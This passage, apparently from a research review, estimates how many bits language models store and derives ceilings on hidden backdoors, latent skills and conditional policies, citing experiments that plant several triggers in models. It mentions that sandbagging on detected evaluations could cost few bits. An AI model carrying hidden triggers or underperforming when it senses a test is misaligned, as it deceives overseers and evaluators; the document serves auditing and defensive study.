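The theorems so far concern networks that take a fixed-length list of numbers, but a transformer reads a sequence of tokens. Its feed-forward layers process each position separately, while its attention layers move information between positions. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) asked how many parameters a transformer needs to store N sequences of n tokens.

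In the next-token setting, each sequence has one label, which the transformer must output at the last position. About √N parameters are enough to memorize the labels of N sequences. This number hardly depends on the length of the sequences, because the transformer applies the same weights at every position.

The construction needs only one attention layer. Feed-forward layers first give each token a number, and the attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence. If the numbers are well chosen, every sequence has a different average, and further feed-forward layers can look up the label as in the construction by Vardi and colleagues. Counting the occurrences of at most N distinct tokens is enough to tell N sequences apart, so assigning numbers to these tokens is another memorization problem of about the same size.

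An average does not depend on order, so the theorem requires two sequences to have the same label if they contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. If the attacker in the running example wants a trigger to work in only one order, the transformer needs information about each token's position, which language models normally have.

In the sequence-to-sequence setting, every position has its own label, so N sequences of n tokens have nN labels, and about √(nN) parameters are enough to memorize them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about 32,000 parameters are enough for a million sequences of 1,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 parameters in the next-token setting. Since attention can tell the sequences apart with about √N parameters, Kajitsuka and Sato conclude that the bottleneck is the feed-forward layers, which attach the labels.

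The two constructions need weights about √N and √(nN) bits long, respectively, so the total is again about one bit per label. Kajitsuka and Sato also proved that the next-token setting requires at least about √N parameters. For sequence-to-sequence prediction, they proved a nearly matching lower limit only for hardmax attention, in which each position attends only to its best matches. Language models usually use softmax attention, which spreads over all positions. It is an open problem whether softmax attention would allow fewer parameters, but it could not reduce the total number of bits.

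Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, studied transformers whose weights have a fixed number of digits. Such a transformer needs on the order of N parameters to memorize N examples, provided the set of symbols is fixed and the sentences are short compared with N. This holds with or without chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

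Chain of thought can help a model carry out a long procedure, but it does not increase the number of possible weight settings. A model that uses it therefore has no more capacity for arbitrary backdoors than the same model answering directly.

At fixed precision, transformers face obstacles to memorization besides storage. For a transformer of any given size, Yu and colleagues found sets of at most ten very long sentences, built from at most five symbols, that it cannot memorize. Most of their results assume that the transformer has no separate information about positions.

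### From suitable weights to trained ones

Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can memorize N inputs with far fewer than N parameters. Ordinary training seems unlikely to find their construction, which depends on setting thousands of digits in a single weight exactly. The question matters less with 16-bit weights, because the file size limits storage to 16 labels per weight.

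Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proved that training a network with about N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can memorize N random points on a sphere with random yes-or-no labels. Guarantees for deep networks were weaker for some time. According to *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022), several required the width of every layer to grow like a large power of N.

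Similar results hold for a simplified model of how transformers store facts. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analysed a d × d weight matrix that links random input vectors to random output vectors. It can store about d² links, or one per weight, up to logarithmic factors. Using a simplified version of the training updates, they showed that both ordinary gradient descent and a newer method, Muon, approach this limit.

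A recent experiment with trained transformers seems at first to show much better scaling. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts, each linking a subject and a relation to a random object. They looked for the narrowest model that could learn every fact in sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the narrowest model had 4,617 parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers.

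These figures exclude the embedding table, which holds a list of trained numbers for each token. Each subject had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and eventually held 99% of the parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found that storage levelled off at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect trained models to exceed the linear limit.

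The following table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, as well as the weights that read the input.

| Result | Assumptions | Parameters | Bits | Proof that gradient training reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues, long weights | Separated inputs, very deep ReLU network | √N | √N each, N in all | None |
| Vardi and colleagues, B-bit weights | Separated inputs, B at most √N | N/B | B each, N in all | None |
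| Kim and colleagues, tiny radius | ρ at most 1/(5N√d) | √N | √N each, N in all | None |
| Kim and colleagues, large radius | ρ above 1/(5√d) | At most Nd²ρ⁴ | At least N/(1 − ρ²) in all, up to Nd | None |
| Kajitsuka and Sato, next token | Separated tokens, one label per sequence | √N | √N each, N in all | None |
| Kajitsuka and Sato, sequence to sequence | Separated tokens, n labels per sequence | √(nN) | √(nN) each, nN in all | None |
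| Yu and colleagues | Fixed precision, few symbols, short sentences | N | Fixed number each, N in all | None |
| Daniely | Random points on a sphere, random yes-or-no labels | N | No limit on precision stated | Yes |

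## Measuring how many bits a trained language model stores

Memorization theorems show how much a network could store with suitable weights, but most don't show how much it stores after training. To measure that, researchers train a language model on data it can learn only by memorizing, then work out how many bits of the data its weights contain.

### The procedure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on sequences of tokens chosen uniformly at random. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method with 2,048 possible tokens, so each token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704 bits.

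If a model gives a sequence probability p, the number of bits needed to encode it, called its code length, is about log₂(1/p), as in the calculation of excess description length. A model with no information about a random sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model needs only 100, the other 604 bits must be in its weights, because anyone with the model and the 100-bit code can reconstruct the whole sequence.

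The measurement takes four steps:

1. Train the model on a set of random sequences until further training adds little.
2. For each sequence, subtract the code length from 704, and count a negative result as zero.
3. Add up the results for the whole training set.
4. Repeat with larger training sets until the total stops rising, then divide the highest total by the number of parameters.

Suppose a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits. A training set of 1,000 sequences contains only 704,000 bits, so the model can store all of it, and the number of bits stored does not show the model's limit. A set of 20,000 sequences contains 14.1 million bits, more than the model can store, so the number stored levels off at 3.6 million, an average of 180 bits per sequence.

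The measured number of bits can exceed the size of the weight file by at most a small overhead. The model demonstrably stores that many bits, but its capacity may be higher, because better training or different weights might store more.

### Why the data must be random

A model trained on English gives a fairly high probability to many sentences outside its training data, so a short code length does not prove that the model has stored a piece of ordinary text. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish unintended memorization (information about a particular training set) from generalization (information about the process that produced the data).

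Each token in a random sequence is independent of all the others, so learning one sequence doesn't help a model predict another. For a new sequence, a model can do no better on average than assign every token the same probability, which gives a code length of 704 bits. Any consistent saving relative to 704 bits on the training sequences must come from storing them. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the models had not seen, and the average saving was below 0.25 bits per sequence in every run.

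Random data is also a good model for arbitrary backdoors, which have no common pattern either.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Across their experiments, Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and the later version of their paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure. Tan and colleagues found 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model, and between 2.0 and 3.4 for adapters.

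Morris and colleagues also compared two number formats. Models with 16-bit weights (bf16) stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models with 32-bit weights (fp32) stored 3.83. Doubling the bits per weight therefore raised the amount stored by only 9%.

At 16 bits per weight, the stored data amounts to 22% of the weight file, so lack of precision does not seem to limit storage. This is probably because training moves the weights in many small, noisy steps, which cannot set their last digits to encode anything in particular. A single threshold unit also gains little from more precise weights.

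Allen-Zhu and Li tested precision differently, by rounding the weights of trained 16-bit models. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed how many facts the models stored. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, even though 4-bit weights have room for 2 bits of knowledge. The rounding probably moved the weights too far from their trained values. A model trained with 4-bit weights from the start might store more.

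### Two bits of factual knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models trained on short English biographies of invented people. It includes only the bits in the names and attributes, not those in the wording of the sentences.

Each person has 47.6 bits of attributes, not counting the name. By the paper's formula, each name adds 4 bits when 10 million people have names drawn from 160 million possibilities, so the whole set contains about 516 million bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters consistently reached a peak of at least 2 bits stored per parameter. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. Models given no more than 1.8 bits of facts per parameter learned them almost perfectly, so about 290 million parameters should be enough for the 10 million people.

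When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was about people who appeared too rarely to be worth learning, and capacity for the useful facts, which appeared 100 times each, fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Other training data may likewise reduce a model's capacity for backdoors planted during the original training, but a distinctive trigger might help as the special token did.

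The type of transformer made little difference after 1,000 appearances. Llama and Mistral designs stored about as much as GPT-2, and so did GPT-2 models without feed-forward layers. The latter result is surprising because those layers are the bottleneck in Kajitsuka and Sato's theorems. After only 100 appearances, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by more than a third.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. An auditor should therefore count all of such a model's parameters, not only the active ones.

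### Why another experiment found only 0.78

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a memorization capacity of just 0.785 bits per parameter. They needed this figure to compare the two processes in grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

The models had two layers and about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each had to learn one random label for every four-token input. There were 115 possible labels, so each label carried 6.8 bits. The largest training set had 9,300 examples.

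Several training settings discouraged memorization. Dropout switched off a random 20% of certain internal values at each step, and strong weight decay pulled all the weights towards zero. Training also stopped once progress had stalled for 100 passes through the data. The score could go below zero, so confident wrong answers could reduce the total. Song and Ye describe the result as the amount their models stored, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

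| Measurement | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Any saving in code length | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random token sequences | Any saving in code length | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Biographies of invented people | Names and attributes | 2 |
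| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Biographies of invented people | Names and attributes | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger sets | Random facts, one token per name | Sets in which the model recalls every fact | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Saving on labels, less the cost of wrong guesses | 0.785 |

The studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't say how much each difference contributes to the gaps between their results. The definition of "stored" clearly matters. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, whereas the random-sequence method gives credit for partly learned sequences. A model usually reaches its highest total when it has more data than it can learn completely. Models trained on the biographies must also learn to recognise names and dates in varied sentences. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography, capacity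 fell slightly, which they attribute to models also memorising the sentence structure.

After some fine-tuning, the biography models could also use their knowledge flexibly to answer questions such as when a person was born. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply does not need this flexibility, so the higher figure from random sequences is the more cautious choice for an auditor.

### Estimating the size of closed models

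These figures are per parameter, but many companies do not publish how many parameters their models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model has to store a fact like the founding year of a small museum because it cannot work it out, as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem.

Li's test began with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, and 1,311 remained after checks for ambiguous names and similar faults. Many of the hardest ask about little-known computer scientists or the founding years of institutions. Li gave the test to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A line fitted to the scores rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size and accounts for 91% of the variation. Li uses this line to estimate a closed model's size from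 its score.

For example, GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% range runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, because an eight-point error in the score changes the estimate by a factor of about 3.2. Only two of the models used for calibration have more than about a trillion parameters, so estimates above that size are even less certain.

Refusals also distort the estimates, because the test scores a refusal as if the model didn't know the answer. The test estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 892 billion for the earlier Opus 4.5. Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. An auditor who relied on the lower estimate would set the storage limit too low.

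An earlier version of the test subtracted points for wrong answers. Two outside reviewers showed that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the size of this penalty and that the scoring did not match its description. Li then removed the penalty.

The test suggests that models' efficiency at storing facts has changed little. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored hardly better than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, which relies more on reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month. Capacity measurements made on older designs may therefore still apply to newer ones. However, the test does not measure bits per parameter, because the answers to all its questions would take up only a tiny part of any model tested. Its estimates depend instead on larger models having learned rarer facts.

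### Choosing a figure for the running example

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model in the running example stores

8 × 10^9 × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Its weight file has 1.28 × 10^11 bits, about 4.4 times as many. With Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, the total would be 1.6 × 10^10 bits.

The file size is a guaranteed upper limit on how much a model stores, whether its weights were trained by any method or set by hand. An auditor should therefore use it for a model from an untrusted source, or for any claim that a certain amount of arbitrary information cannot fit. The measured figure is how much a model stores after ordinary training. It is more realistic for a model whose developer is known to have trained it in the usual way, but it does not rule out that the model stores more.

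Someone who edits the weights directly might exceed the measured capacity. Since 8-bit weights preserve a model's knowledge, an attacker could probably change many of the finer digits in a 16-bit file without much effect on that knowledge. Eight spare bits per weight would amount to 6.4 × 10^10 bits, more than twice the measured capacity. Data stored there would affect the model's behaviour only if the network could read it. The networks of Vardi and colleagues can do this, but they need layers designed for the purpose. It is unclear how much an attacker could add to a working language model in this way.

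### Common errors

Stopping training too early makes capacity look smaller than it is. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their small model, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the number of steps added only 2–4%.

The last part of a model's capacity takes especially long to fill. Song and Ye found that the time to memorize random labels grew exponentially with the share of the measured capacity the labels filled. By their formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100.

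Researchers comparing models of different sizes can also mistake training speed for capacity. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorize a random sequence after fewer exposures, and that large ones can memorize it after one. If every model trains for the same number of steps, the smaller ones may be further from their capacity limits.

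Poorly chosen training settings have a similar effect. Basareh and colleagues repeated their experiment but tuned only the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the number of examples per step. Ten times as many facts then required about 30 times as many parameters outside the embedding table. With more thorough tuning, the number of parameters needed grew far more slowly.

Extrapolating from small models is also risky. The running example has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained, and about 400,000 times as many as the largest in Song and Ye's capacity measurement. Basareh and colleagues measured between 0.72 and 1.80 bits per parameter for the five smallest sets of facts, and the result levelled off near 2 only for larger sets. Testing only the smallest models would have led them to underestimate the capacity of the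 rest.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models that had nothing to store except random sequences. A working language model also uses its weights for grammar, facts and skills, so its free space is smaller than the measured capacity, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much is left. When Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of text, the models memorized until their capacity was full. With still more text, the models held less information about the particular training set and began to generalize.

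Earlier training on ordinary text can also make random data harder for a model to learn. Before any training on random sequences, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million parameters, needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a sequence containing 704 bits of information, because it assigned higher probabilities to ordinary text. Training had to correct this bias before the measurement could register any stored bits.

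The figure of 2.9 × 10^10 bits is therefore an estimate of everything that ordinary training can store in the model, including useful knowledge. Adding many arbitrary backdoors to a full model may require overwriting some of that knowledge, and ordinary tests might then show that the model has become worse.

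## Calculating a ceiling on backdoors, latent skills and conditional policies

Dividing the bits a model can store by the bits each behaviour takes gives a ceiling on the number of hidden behaviours. The calculations below use three budgets for the running example. The largest is the weight file's 1.28 × 10^11 bits, and the next is the measured capacity of 2.88 × 10^10 bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. The smallest is 1% of measured capacity, or 2.88 × 10^8 bits, to illustrate the free space that might be left in a working model.

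### Backdoors in the running example

If a model has K arbitrary backdoors, each trigger takes 51 − log₂ K + 1.44 bits and each response takes 10. The largest K that fits a budget of B bits therefore satisfies

K × (62.44 − log₂ K) = B.

K appears both inside and outside the logarithm, so we solve the equation by repeated substitution. For measured capacity, we start by guessing that K is one billion. Its logarithm is 29.90, so each backdoor takes 32.54 bits, and the budget fits 2.88 × 10^10 / 32.54 = 885 million backdoors. Putting 885 million back into the logarithm gives 32.72 bits per backdoor and 880 million backdoors. Another round hardly changes the result.

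| Budget | Total bits | Bits per backdoor | Most backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of measured capacity | 2.88 × 10^8 | 39.7 | 7.3 million |
| Measured capacity | 2.88 × 10^10 | 32.7 | 880 million |
| Weight file | 1.28 × 10^11 | 30.5 | 4.2 billion |

The last two rows describe a model that stores nothing except backdoors. Even with 880 million triggers, only about one three-token string in 2.6 million would set off a response.

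Adding a fourth token to the trigger multiplies the number of possible triggers by 131,072, but at measured capacity it only lowers the ceiling from 880 million to about 570 million. Giving each backdoor its own reply of 20 arbitrary tokens lowers the ceiling more, to 79 million. If the attacker accepts one false trigger per million strings, the ceiling rises by about a tenth.

None of these figures limits backdoors that follow a rule, such as a keyed hash.

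### Backdoors on top of a correct classifier

The division treats a model as empty storage, but an attacker usually needs the model to keep working. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied how many backdoors a class of yes-or-no classifiers can hold while still answering ordinary inputs correctly. Their attacker changes inputs with "patches" that don't alter the correct answer. For example, a spam email with a special character added is still spam, but a backdoored filter might let through every email that contains the character.

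Their central definition concerns sets of inputs that ordinary data never contain, or contain with probability zero. They call such sets irrelevant. Take k of these sets, with no overlap, and label each set yes or no. There are 2^k ways to do this. The class can memorize the k sets on top of the correct classifier if, for every one of these labellings, it contains a classifier that

- gives every input in each set that set's label, and
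- agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this is possible.

The definition resembles shattering, with whole sets in place of single inputs. If we pick one input from each of the k memorized sets, the class shatters those k inputs, so the memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension. A set may contain many inputs, such as every spam email with the special character, and still count as one backdoor.

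Manoj and Blum proved that an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own patch and target answer, if the model class can memorize k of the sets that the patches produce. If it can memorize none of them, no backdoor meets their criteria for a successful attack.

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, but ordinary data lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. The weights can then change in 950 directions without affecting any ordinary answer, and Manoj and Blum show that the memorization capacity is at least 950. Confining patterns to this subspace also reduces the number a threshold unit can store from 2,000 to 100. When data have a simple structure, a classifier can therefore memorize fewer typical inputs but has plenty of room for unusual triggers.

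Their example of a problem with no room for backdoors is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose all possible inputs lie in a disc, and every part of it, however small, sometimes receives ordinary data. The classifier's boundary must be a line through the centre, and one such line is correct. Any other line would mislabel two wedges of the disc, including the ordinary inputs that fall there. Only the correct line labels all ordinary inputs correctly, so an attacker has nothing to adjust. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex shapes in any number of dimensions, leaving out points exactly on the correct boundary.

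Data that cover every region do not always prevent backdoors, because the class of functions may be more flexible than the task requires. For example, a class of functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 may allow up to 20 switches between yes and no, when the correct rule switches only four times. The 16 spare switches let the class memorize at least eight irrelevant sets, because two extra switches are enough to give a single point its own answer.

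For yes-or-no questions in the running example, the memorization capacity is at most 1.28 × 10^11, the number of bits in the file. This is about 30 times the ceiling of 4.2 billion backdoors, because Manoj and Blum fix the sets in advance, so each takes only one bit to label. The earlier calculation also counts the bits needed to specify each trigger and its ten-bit response.

A memorization capacity of zero would be weak reassurance for a language model. If every three-token string had some tiny chance of appearing in ordinary text, no set of strings would be irrelevant, so the capacity would be zero by definition. The model could still misbehave on a string that appears once in 10^15 prompts. The proof rules out such a backdoor only because the attack must succeed however much clean data the developer uses. With enough clean data, the string would eventually appear with its correct answer,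 but that would take more data than any real training set contains.

### Representing features and computing them

Skills are harder to count than triggers because they share parts. Researchers often describe these parts as features, which are properties of the input that the network detects, such as "this text is in French". A network can have more features than neurons (its units), an arrangement called superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study in which researchers identified about 12 million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

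*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features and one neuron. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the neuron stores the first minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. The method fails only when both are present, because the neuron then stores 0, as it does when both are absent. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input out of 10,000.

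In larger networks, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron values. A space with n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent exponentially many features, provided only a few are active at once. Otherwise, the small overlaps between directions add up and obscure the signal.

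A skill needs more than this, because the network also has to compute new features from existing ones. Adler and Shavit studied networks that compute m output features, each present exactly when two particular input features are both present. The network's layout is fixed, and its parameters determine which pairs it combines and the order of the results.

Their lower limit comes from the same kind of counting as the file-size limit. Even for one fixed list of pairs, m outputs can appear in m! different orders, and each order is a different function. The parameters therefore need at least

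log₂ m! ≈ m × (log₂ m − 1.44) bits,

which is of order m log m. With a fixed number of bits each, the number of parameters must also be of order m log m. If the network has a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, it has on the order of n² parameters, and so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

Doubling the number of neurons per layer raises the limit on computed features by slightly less than a factor of four, but it roughly squares the number of features the layer can represent. An auditor who estimated the number of skills a model could have by counting nearly perpendicular directions would therefore get far too high a figure.

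Adler and Shavit also proved that the limit stays of the same order if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below one half, of suitably chosen inputs. They point out that a limit that allows errors cannot cover functions that differ on only one input. A network that lacks a single-trigger backdoor is wrong on just one input, so it would still count as almost perfectly correct. Only the version of the count that allows no errors applies to exact triggers.

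The limit is close to the best possible. Adler and Shavit constructed networks that compute any m such pairs with on the order of √m × log m neurons and m × (log m)² parameters, when at most two input features are active. For input features that appear in few pairs, they assign each output a random group of neurons and connect both of its inputs to that group. Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive, so one active input gives 0 and two give 1. The groups overlap, which creates some noise, but averaging over each group and then rounding removes it. They cite later work that found the same arrangement in small networks trained by gradient descent.

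### Newer results on superposition

Shi and colleagues stress that the n²/log n limit applies to a network layout that must be able to carry out every task in a family. A single specialised task may need far fewer neurons. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the combinations of all pairs of d features, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as √d. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, for which Adler and Shavit's formula gives about four million neurons, ignoring constant factors. The square root of a million is 1,000, but this ignores logarithmic factors that may be large.

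These results are compatible because "combine every pair" is a single rule, so the network doesn't have to store which pairs to combine or their order. The limit on computed features applies only to arbitrary collections of features.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact thresholds. It calculates how many numbers a layer needs to store features with random directions so that separate threshold units can read every pairwise combination. For a million features, of which 20 are active, its formulas give between about 3,200 and 5,400 numbers, depending on how the units' thresholds are set and how reliability is defined. The layer must be larger to keep the average number of errors close to zero than to make all outputs almost certainly correct, because a few rare cases can dominate the average. All the units use the same stored features,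 so a single bad reading can cause many errors at once.

Those 3,200 to 5,400 numbers only store the features. Reading out all the pairs would take 500 billion threshold units, more than 60 times the number of parameters in the running example.

It is less clear how close training can get to this limit. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 hidden neurons seemed to compute 100 features, because it had a lower error than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of features in the target outputs and disappeared without it. Another study trained a network on the unmixed task but penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. That network did share neurons between features, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features.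 Trained models may therefore compute far fewer features than the limit allows, depending on the training objective.

### How many latent skills could fit

To apply the count of orders to the running example, we find the largest number of computed features, m, for which log₂ m! fits the budget. This is about one billion if the budget is the measured capacity, and 4.2 billion if it is the size of the weight file. If the order of the outputs does not matter and the model combines pairs of a million existing features, the measured capacity is enough for about 3.3 billion computed features.

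Each of these features only detects whether two others are both present, and a useful skill would probably need many of them. To estimate how many whole skills could fit, we can use the random secret code for every token as an example. Each such code takes about 2.04 million bits, so at most 14,100 fit within measured capacity. The weight file has room for 62,800, and 1% of measured capacity has room for 141.

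The count is much larger for skills that the model already has. Suppose that each hidden skill needs its own trigger and its own setting of 13 parameters to bring it out, which together take at most 259 bits. By bit count alone, 111 million of these skills would fit within measured capacity. This is not a ceiling, because each skill may take fewer than 259 bits, in which case more would fit.

The calculation also covers only skills that someone adds. When ordinary training produces a latent skill, the skill's bits are already part of what the model has learned. Many latent skills may combine more basic abilities, so there can be a very large number of them.

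### Conditional policies

Suppose a switch depends on k features of the context, each either present or absent, such as whether the prompt mentions a test or whether the user writes in French. These features can occur in 2^k combinations. If the switch is completely arbitrary, the model has to store whether it is on or off for each combination, which takes 2^k bits.

At measured capacity, the network can store an on-or-off choice for every combination of 34 binary features, which takes 2^34, or about 1.7 × 10^10, bits. A 35th feature would raise this to 3.4 × 10^10 bits, more than the 2.88 × 10^10 available. The limit is 36 features using the whole weight file and 28 using 1% of measured capacity, so 444 times as many bits allow only eight more features. If the policy instead chooses one of 1,024 responses for each combination, the limit at measured capacity is 31 features.

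Policies that follow a rule can depend on far more features. A rule might require some of 300 features to be present, require others to be absent, and ignore the rest. Each feature then has three options, so specifying the rule takes 300 × log₂ 3 ≈ 476 bits, even though the features can combine in about 2 × 10^90 ways. Measured capacity is enough for roughly 60 million of these rules, each with its own response.

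In an intermediate case, a switch might depend on only ten of the 300 features, but in an arbitrary way. Specifying which ten takes about 60 bits, and a table of the switch's setting for each combination of them takes 1,024, so the whole policy takes about 1,084 bits.

Features of real prompts are often related, so fewer combinations occur. If 50 features occur in only a million combinations, an arbitrary switch over those combinations takes a million bits, because the model's behaviour on the others doesn't matter. The limit of 34 therefore applies only if the features vary independently and the attacker cares about every combination.

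These estimates assume that the model already detects the features. Any new features would need their own parameters, and the limits on computed features would apply to them.

The limit on arbitrary switches rules out very little for an auditor. To sandbag, a model only has to detect whether the context looks like an evaluation, which it may already do for other reasons. Linking that detection to worse performance could take a few dozen bits.

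### Experiments with several triggers in one model

The largest count discussed here comes from a benign use of triggers. A developer can train a model to give secret responses to secret prompts, then use these prompt-response pairs, called fingerprints, to recognise copies of the model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports adding 24,576 fingerprints to one model without a significant drop in performance. Earlier methods had embedded up to 100 fingerprints.

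Using the running example's bit counts, 24,576 backdoors would take about 1.2 million bits, or 0.004% of measured capacity. The ceiling of 880 million backdoors is about 36,000 times that number. However, some kinds of fingerprint caused problems at much smaller numbers. When the secret prompts were in English and the responses were random, performance fell significantly beyond 256 fingerprints. Lack of capacity cannot explain this. The model may have started to give odd responses to other English prompts, since nothing obvious distinguishes the secret ones.

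Researchers who plant several different behaviours in one model have used far fewer triggers. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested useful triggers, which made a model refuse harmful requests, change its style, unlock restricted answers or identify itself. In separate models, the triggers worked 97% of the time on average, and the behaviours appeared without a trigger less than 2% of the time.

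Putting all four triggers in one model caused little interference in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 9B, the trigger for restricted answers, which had worked 82% of the time on its own, became much less reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the behaviours share parts of the model and can compete, with stronger ones such as refusal overriding weaker ones. Four arbitrary backdoors would take only about 240 bits in the running example, so interference can evidently begin when almost all of a model's capacity is still unused.

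Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied interactions among eight backdoors. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The backdoors came in pairs:

- switching to French or German
- describing a positive or negative situation
- writing one of two fixed sentences
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

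Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured how often the other seven still worked on 1,000 new texts.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing a fixed-sentence backdoor left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Training on clean text without triggers had no such effects, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression.

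Removing a backdoor also affected backdoors added at a different stage of training. Gaperon already had its French and German backdoors from its original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

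To see why removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the activity of the model's components. A removal was more likely to suppress another backdoor if its changes were similar to those made by removing that backdoor directly. The average rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the other backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

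This suggests that the backdoors share components, as one would expect if they reuse parts the model already has. But all eight triggers had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Backdoors with triggers of different lengths or kinds might be more independent.

Either explanation makes hidden behaviours harder to count. Eight triggers may share mechanisms, and together they may use less of the network's capacity than the sum of what each would need alone. Removing several backdoors at once also doesn't show how many others remain.

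### Why no experiment comes near the ceiling

Researchers have filled models with random sequences, but no comparable experiment has filled a working language model with arbitrary backdoors. One obstacle is the amount of training text needed. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter after each fact had appeared 1,000 times. At that capacity, the running example has room for about 480 million backdoors. If each backdoor takes three tokens for the trigger and one for the response, showing all of them 1,000 times would take about 1.9 trillion tokens.

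Checking the result would also take a lot of computation. With eight backdoors, researchers can remove each one and test the other seven, which makes 56 comparisons per model. The same experiment with 24,576 fingerprints would take about 600 million comparisons and a separate training run to remove each fingerprint.

There is also little reason to bring a model near the ceiling. An attacker may need only one backdoor, and researchers learn more from a few that they can study closely. A model with that many hidden behaviours would have lost most of its useful knowledge, so it would not be a realistic example to study.

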